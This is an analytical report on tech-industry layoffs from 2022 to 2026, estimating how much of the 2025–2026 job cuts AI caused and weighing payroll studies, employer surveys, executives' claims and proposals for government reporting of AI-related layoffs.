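Most people who lost tech jobs early in the first wave found new ones quickly. *Big Tech workers, from Meta to Amazon, had a horrible year* (Thier, 2022) cites a Revelio Labs analysis in which 72% of them, and 79% of the software engineers, had a new job within three months, and 52% earned more than before. The jobs site ZipRecruiter found that 79% of all laid-off tech workers had a new job within three months, but it surveyed only people who had started a new job between April and October 2022, so it left out everyone still looking.

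Those who lost their jobs that winter had a harder time finding work, at least at first. Just over 10% of Yosifova's sample had found jobs by January 2023. Many had been looking for only a few weeks, and 365 Data Science's *The Aftermath of the Big Tech Layoffs* suggested that some had used their severance pay to take a break. It also found that more of the sample started jobs in February and March. The low early figure therefore doesn't contradict Revelio's, but Revelio's covers people who had mostly started looking before Meta, Amazon and Google made their large cuts.

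Many workers left the tech industry during the first wave. Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025) found that more than 60% of tech employees who changed jobs in mid-2023 went to companies outside tech, compared with about half before mid-2022. Education, aerospace, energy and finance were among the industries that gained workers. Pay rose by an average of 18.6% for people who stayed in tech and 12% for those who left. These figures include people who resigned for a better offer, so the average increase for people who were laid off was probably lower.

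Pay after a job change looks worse in the second wave. According to Revelio figures in Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers who changed jobs in late 2025 accepted pay cuts of more than 10%, the highest share in at least a decade. These workers came from every industry, so they can't be compared directly with the tech workers of 2022. But the figure does show that laid-off tech workers now have fewer good alternatives outside the industry too.

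Goldman Sachs estimated that people who lose jobs in occupations disrupted by technology take about a month longer than others to find work and earn over 3% less in real terms when they do, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AI layoffs are leading to longer job searches and lower pay* (2026) adds that many of them move into more routine work that needs less skill. The estimate is for disrupted occupations, not tech companies, so it may cover a bank's data-entry clerk but not a recruiter whom Amazon dismisses because it is hiring less.

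The fall in vacancies explains much of the change. In late 2022, tech job postings were still rising in most large American cities, and in San Francisco they were 14.3% higher than a year earlier, according to data from the jobs site Dice reported by CIO Dive. By July 2025, tech postings on Indeed, another jobs site, were 36% below their early 2020 level. Hiring also fell steeply. The twelve large companies SignalFire tracks hired 63% more people at the 2022 peak than in 2019. They now hire 25% fewer than in 2019, which is less than half as many as at the peak.

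Most of that fall happened before the second wave. Hiring crashed in early 2023, recovered slowly, then began to decline again in 2025. People laid off in May 2022 faced a far better market than those laid off the following January, although both groups belong to the first wave. The wider economy has also weakened. Helhoski and VanderKnyff noted that unemployment rose from 3.5% in late 2022 to 4.4% in February 2026. Brendon Bernard, an economist at Indeed, told O'Brien that tech postings had moved much like those in the rest of the economy, including postings for jobs with little exposure to AI.

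### Cutting and hiring at the same time

In May 2026 US tech companies announced more job cuts than any other industry and also the largest hiring plans, according to Entrepreneur's *US Tech Layoffs Hit a Two-Year High in May* (2026), which drew on Challenger's figures. An industry can cut some jobs while filling others, and companies have to replace people who resign even when they aren't growing. SignalFire estimates that about 9% of engineers leave their companies each year, so a company with 10,000 engineers would have to hire about 900 a year to keep that number.

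US tech employment has fallen by only 0.7% since 2023, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. Employers announced hundreds of thousands of cuts over the same period, so they must have hired almost as many people as they lost.

Tech's place at the top of the list of hiring plans also doesn't mean that its hiring was strong. Challenger counts only plans that employers announce, and a few large announcements can put an industry first. Industry totals also can't support Entrepreneur's conclusion that the companies cutting the most were hiring the most, because one company may be hiring while another cuts. In 2026, Meta closed 6,000 vacancies while cutting 8,000 jobs. The closed vacancies don't appear in any count of layoffs, but they matter almost as much as the job cuts to people looking for work.

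Companies have protected engineering more than other departments when they hire. SignalFire compares hiring over the past year with 2019:

| Occupation | Twelve large tech companies | Early-stage startups |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11% | +7% |
| Marketing | −36% | −18% |
| Product management | −39% | +2% |
| Design | −48% | −22% |

Engineers now make up 55% of new hires at the large companies, up from 46% in 2019. Their share rose because hiring fell further in other occupations than in engineering. Startups hire at close to their 2019 rate overall, but their teams are getting smaller, so they can't hire everyone the large companies lay off.

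Demand has also shifted within engineering. According to SignalFire, the share of engineers who specialise in AI and machine learning has grown by 39% since ChatGPT's release. The share of research engineers has grown by 28%, and the share of forward-deployed engineers, who work with customers to install and adapt AI systems, by 30%. The share of front-end engineers, who build the parts of a program that users see, has fallen by about 25%. Some companies are also hiring people to sell AI. Early in 2025, Ford and Day reported that Salesforce planned to cut more than 1,000 jobs while recruiting sales staff for its AI products.

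The new jobs are too few to replace those lost. In July 2025 Indeed's postings for machine-learning engineers were 59% above their early 2020 level, while those for software engineers were 49% below it, according to Pin, a recruitment software company. Because machine learning is a much smaller field, tech postings as a whole were still down by more than a third. Even machine-learning postings were below their 2022 peak, O'Brien reported. A front-end developer who retrains for AI work will therefore find fewer openings than specialists in that field did during the boom.

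## How much of the 2025–2026 cutting did AI cause?

AI may account for about 30% to 45% of the job cuts that US tech companies announced in 2026, based on a rough comparison with earlier years and other industries. Its share of the 2025 cuts was probably much smaller. These estimates cover layoffs that AI caused in any way, including through companies' hopes for the technology and their spending on it. AI had taken over the work in only some of these cases, and nobody has counted how many. Labour-market studies don't settle the question, because most measure hiring or cover the whole economy, where tech layoffs barely show up.

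### Three ways AI can cost someone a job

AI caused a job cut if the employer would otherwise have kept the job. By that test, all three AI-related reasons companies give can count: software has taken over the work, managers expect it to, or the company wants to spend the salary on AI.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the definition. The middle row uses Challenger's counts. The 78% figure comes from Layoffs.fyi, as quoted in *"To Focus on AI" Is Doing a Lot of Work*, a blog post by the design firm ZURB.

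| Meaning of "caused by AI" | Examples | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Salesforce's support posts | Not counted |
| The employer names AI as a reason | Cloudflare, Atlassian, Snap | Between about half and 71% of US tech cuts |
| The company says it is refocusing on AI | Meta, Cisco | 78% of companies making cuts |

The last figure counts companies, not jobs, and almost any tech company that reorganised in 2026 could also say it was refocusing on AI.

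Even the best-documented layoffs are hard to classify. Block dismissed just over 4,000 people in February. Its main evidence about AI was its statement that output per engineer had risen by 40%, but engineers made up less than 30% of those dismissed. AI may have taken over work in other departments too, but the 40% figure doesn't apply to them.

### An estimate from the totals

A simple way to estimate AI's share is to compare tech cuts with those of 2024. That year is a reasonable guide to how many jobs tech companies would have cut without AI, because employers across the whole US economy attributed only 12,742 cuts to it. Tech companies announced about 134,000 cuts for all reasons in 2024, by Challenger's count. At that rate, they would have announced about 123,000 in the first eleven months of 2026. They announced 178,450, and the extra 55,000 or so are 31% of the total. By the same method,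 AI's share of the 2025 cuts was about 13%.

As another benchmark, employers outside government and tech announced about a third fewer cuts in 2026 than in 2025. If tech companies had reduced their cuts as much, they would have announced about 103,000. They announced about 76,000 more than that, which is just over two-fifths of their total.

Both calculations attribute to AI everything that made 2026 unusual for tech companies, including pressure from investors, so they may be too high. They may also be too low, because companies that had finished correcting their pandemic overhiring would have had less reason to cut jobs than in 2024. If tech companies would have cut fewer than about 89,000 jobs without AI, roughly a quarter below the 2024 rate, AI caused most of the 2026 cuts.

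Roger Lee's worldwide count shows a smaller increase that AI could have caused. He recorded 123,305 layoffs in 2026 by the start of September, compared with about 102,000 at the average rate for 2024, so the excess was 17% of the layoffs he recorded. His total for 2025 was lower than his total for 2024, though AI could still have caused some layoffs in 2025 if other causes were fading.

### The case that companies are exaggerating

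Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known description of AI washing at a summit in India in February 2026. He said some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, according to Fortune (2026). But he also said there was "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs", though he didn't know the percentages. Altman has a commercial interest in both claims, because OpenAI benefits if customers believe its products can do people's jobs, but not if the public blames it for unemployment.

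Many of the companies that cited AI had other reasons to cut jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI replacing tech workers or providing an excuse for job cuts?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gives several examples. Meta had spent about $80 billion on the metaverse before retreating from it. Block had tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2022. Mark Mahaney, the Evercore analyst who estimated Meta's savings, called AI "a nice excuse" and said that some of the companies using that excuse may have overhired or be losing market share.

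Snap had particularly strong reasons to cut jobs apart from AI. When its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, he credited AI with making small teams more effective but also said the company needed to turn a profit. Snap had done so in only three quarters since listing its shares in 2017. Reuters' *Corporate America continues job cuts in 2026 in efficiency push* (2026) reports that an activist investor, Irenic Capital Management, had begun pressing Snap weeks before the layoffs to improve its performance. Snap would probably have cut many of these jobs without AI.

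Critics also point out that Snap and other companies still employ far more people than before the pandemic, which suggests that they are still correcting their overhiring. But a larger headcount is a sign of overhiring only if the company's work hasn't grown as much. At the end of 2023, Meta employed 50% more people than in 2019, but its revenue was 91% higher.

Erika McEntarfer, a labour economist at Stanford who ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) until August 2025, told TechTarget that a company is "not really laying people off because of AI" if it lacks mature AI agents able to replace them. The research firm Forrester similarly found that many organisations announcing AI layoffs lacked tested applications that could fill the roles, Forkast reported.

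McEntarfer's definition is stricter than Altman's. Suppose a company dismisses a hundred programmers because its chief executive wrongly believes that agents can replace them. McEntarfer would not call that an AI layoff, because the agents can't do the work. But it isn't AI washing by Altman's description, because the company would have kept the programmers if AI didn't exist. Evidence that the technology wasn't ready therefore shows that companies were mistaken or exaggerated, but AI may still have influenced their decisions.

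In HRD America's *AI jobs apocalypse?*, McEntarfer suggested checking a company's finances and which jobs it cut to tell whether AI caused a layoff. She said a real AI layoff should fall on particular roles and teams, whereas thinning out a layer of management is "typical cost cutting". Salesforce's claim about its support staff fits her description of an AI layoff, while Amazon's repeated references to layers and bureaucracy describe ordinary cost-cutting.

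In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics concluded that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale and might be using it as cover for routine cuts (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to the supporting figures in Fortune (2026), US employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. Oxford Economics also suspected that some companies were "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story".

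The first part of that argument is now out of date. In the first eight months of 2026, employers attributed slightly more cuts to AI than to market and economic conditions. The suspicion that companies cite AI to present layoffs as good news is harder to dismiss, since doing so can win over investors.

### The case that AI's part is real and growing

Investors were already enthusiastic about AI in 2024, so companies had a motive to cite it as a reason for layoffs then. Yet employers attributed eleven times as many cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 as in all of 2024. That motive alone can't explain the increase. AI tools improved greatly over that time, so many companies may be describing a real change. Citing AI may also have become more acceptable after a few large employers did it.

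Executives have become more specific about what AI tools do. In April 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told investors he was seeing more cases of one or two people building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months. Even if such cases are common, Meta still has to decide whether to build more or employ fewer people. It did some of both, moving 7,000 employees to AI work while dismissing 8,000.

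Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that laying off 1,100 people in May 2026 was "not a cost-cutting exercise". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, in an essay for the Wall Street Journal, he predicted AI agents would replace "measurers", meaning middle managers and people in areas such as internal audit, compliance, finance and marketing. Prince named particular jobs, as McEntarfer recommends, but most of them are overheads, where a company trying to save money would also look first.

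The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey about AI layoffs in the same way for several years, so its survey tracks the trend better than announcements do. According to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), 4% of the service firms that used AI said in August 2026 that they had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier, and no manufacturer reported any such layoffs.

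The increase is larger as a share of all service firms, because the proportion using AI also rose, from 40% to 61%. About 0.4% of all service firms reported AI layoffs in 2025, and about 2.4% did in 2026. Both shares are small, and the first is so small that rounding could change the comparison considerably. But the increase supports the claim that AI layoffs are becoming more common.

The survey also found a less visible effect on hiring. About 15% of service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, while 13% had hired more. More than a third had retrained staff. The survey doesn't show how many jobs each firm added or left unfilled, so the net effect on hiring is unclear.

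Firms have overestimated how many people they would dismiss because of AI. Campus Technology (2025) reported that 13% of service firms expected in 2025 to make AI layoffs within six months. About the same share had expected to do so a year earlier, but very few did, according to HR Dive. Firms that wait can drop their planned layoffs if the software works less well than expected, an option that tech companies lose when they cut early based on forecasts.

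The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) uses unemployment insurance claims, which people file after losing their jobs, instead of employers' explanations. It found suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI had higher layoff rates. It addresses the question more directly than most research because it measures job losses in California, where many large tech companies are based. It still can't show whether AI took over the work, since overhiring may also have been worst in the same occupations.

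### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most influential study of AI and jobs, found a large gap in employment among young workers but no rise in dismissals to explain it. The study used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

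They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022).

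Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The gap among young workers came from weaker hiring. They left their jobs less often than before, and the drop in departures was no smaller in jobs with high exposure to AI than in jobs with little. If AI were causing employers to dismiss young staff in large numbers, departures should have risen. The results also barely changed when the researchers excluded technology firms. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that AI is making it harder to start a career than that AI caused the tech layoffs.

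The kind of AI use mattered too. Using records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, the researchers separated occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Employment of young workers fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of automation (a typical difference between occupations). Use as an aid was not linked to lower employment among young workers, and it was linked to slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. This pattern is more consistent with an effect of AI than with a general slump.

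### Was it AI or the end of the boom?

Interest rates rose and the pandemic boom ended at almost the same time as ChatGPT appeared, so their effects are hard to separate. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by McEntarfer and two colleagues at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two studies in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised rates but before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT could therefore hardly have caused the start of that decline.

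Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to rates. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, the same as without the adjustment. In an earlier reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they also argued that interest rates were a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring in particular. The test's measure of rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

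Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. If the job market for graduates weakened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

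The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020 young workers' employment in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17, more than half, took employment well below its earlier relative level. Overhiring can explain the start of the decline, but it poorly explains why the decline continued until 2026.

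According to SIEPR, after Brynjolfsson's team added more controls, the decline among beginners was not notable until 2024. That timing fits AI as a cause better, since companies were using more capable models by then. The study therefore gives little support for blaming AI for the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

National data show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, small enough to be chance, in the Census Bureau's large household survey. ADP's sample contains more large firms than the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson's team describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

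### Why other studies find so little

Most studies of the whole American labour market find no clear effect of AI, but they would probably miss the tech layoffs even if AI had caused all of them. The 178,450 job cuts that tech companies announced by November 2026 equal about 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. If every announced cut had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

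The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the most vulnerable occupations should make up a shrinking share of employment. The first report, which Brookings described in October 2025, found the labour market broadly stable 33 months after the release. An update on 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

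This method is good at detecting when an occupation disappears, but less good at detecting layoffs spread across a company. If Amazon dismisses engineers, recruiters and lawyers in proportion to their numbers, the mix of occupations doesn't change. The method also can't detect when an engineer loses a job at Meta and finds one at a bank.

Unemployment figures have a similar limitation. SIEPR reported that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But government statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, who are among the people AI is most likely to affect.

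Two recent studies of graduates reached different results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

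Both findings could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed. A fall among the graduates with the most exposed degrees may also not show up in an average for all graduates. Fairlie and Wu used a household survey, which gives an early view but contains few recent graduates in any one occupation.

Software developers have fared better than the layoff headlines suggest. In a Federal Reserve study cited by HRD America, growth in programming employment in IT services and software development slowed from about 5% a year to almost zero after ChatGPT's release, but employment did not collapse. SIEPR's review found that vacancies for developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year. Companies would be unlikely to advertise for more programmers if AI agents had made most of them unnecessary.

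### What employers and executives report

Surveys of executives also find little effect, but they usually count companies rather than workers. In a survey reported in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026), more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their companies. SIEPR cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which 80% said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms report any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.

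These answers are compatible with large AI layoffs in tech, because each company counts once, however many jobs it cuts. In a survey of 1,000 companies that included Amazon, its 30,000 corporate job cuts would be one answer in a thousand. But the surveys are evidence against the idea that most employers are replacing people with AI. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* of the supposed mass replacement of workers by AI that "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

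Researchers can also compare companies that use AI with those that don't. This tests AI's effect more directly than comparing occupations by their exposure to AI, because exposure measures what AI could do, whether or not a firm uses it. In a study that SIEPR reviewed, the payments company Ramp found that firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. The increase came mainly from the firms that spent the most on AI per employee.

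However, growing companies buy more of everything, so their growth may have led them to adopt AI, rather than AI causing the growth. Ramp's customers also include unusually many technology firms. A large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers found that using AI changed workers' tasks but not their employment, hours or earnings. Denmark's labour market differs from America's, and the data predate the agents that tech companies adopted in 2026.

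A study described by Mark Ma in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) found a measurable link between productivity and layoffs tied to AI announcements, but none between productivity and managers' optimism about AI. The link with layoffs can't show that AI did the work of the people who left, because dismissing surplus staff changes a company's output per employee whether or not it uses AI.

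The New York Fed's 2025 survey, Yale's first report and the Oxford Economics analysis came before most of the large layoffs of 2026, and before coding agents could do as much as they can now. The latest payroll data, the 2026 New York Fed survey and the study of summer unemployment do cover at least part of the spring peak in layoffs, and none of them shows widespread job losses.

The payroll data don't show a sudden change when agents arrived either. The gap for young workers reached 15% by July 2025, widening by about half a percentage point a month after ChatGPT's release. It then grew slightly more slowly, to 19% by June 2026. The New York Fed's layoff figures rose more abruptly, so the newest tools may have affected dismissals more than entry-level hiring. That would reverse the earlier pattern, but 4% of service firms in one region is too little evidence to establish it.

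### Can governments make employers disclose AI's role?

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its mass-layoff reporting form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the cuts and, if so, which technology. By early 2026 no employer had ticked the box, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among those that had filed notices.

The lack of ticks doesn't prove that AI caused no layoffs in New York. A company can truthfully answer that it hasn't automated the jobs it is cutting if it is cutting them to pay for data centres or because it expects to automate them next year. Employers may also be more cautious on a state form than in a message to investors. Still, it is awkward if companies attribute their layoffs to AI but won't confirm this to a labour department. The form also misses jobs that disappear when employers leave vacancies unfilled, as Salesforce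 did in customer support.

A bill by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would track job losses to AI nationally by requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). Companies would also report the people they hired or retrained because of AI and the positions they left unfilled. Including unfilled positions would help, since the best evidence of AI's effect so far concerns hiring. But the bill would still rely on employers to judge whether AI was the cause.

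In September 2025, 40 economists urged the Labor Department to collect more data on AI and employment, according to HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI's impact* (2025). Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) warned that the government had lacked adequate data when trade and earlier technologies displaced millions of workers, and that it risked repeating the mistake.

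By August 2026 the Labor Department was turning to large tech companies for data on AI and jobs, as Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reported. These companies have detailed records of how people use their products, but they also sell AI, and some are making the layoffs in question. Keith Sonderling, one of the department's leaders, acknowledged that many people no longer trust the BLS, which he blamed on a large revision to its job figures. President Trump had fired McEntarfer as head of the BLS in August 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data.

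California's tracker uses unemployment claims that the state already collects, so researchers can follow layoffs by occupation without waiting for a new law or asking employers for their reasons. To identify the layoffs that AI caused, they would also need to know which employers had adopted AI, when, and which tasks it took over.
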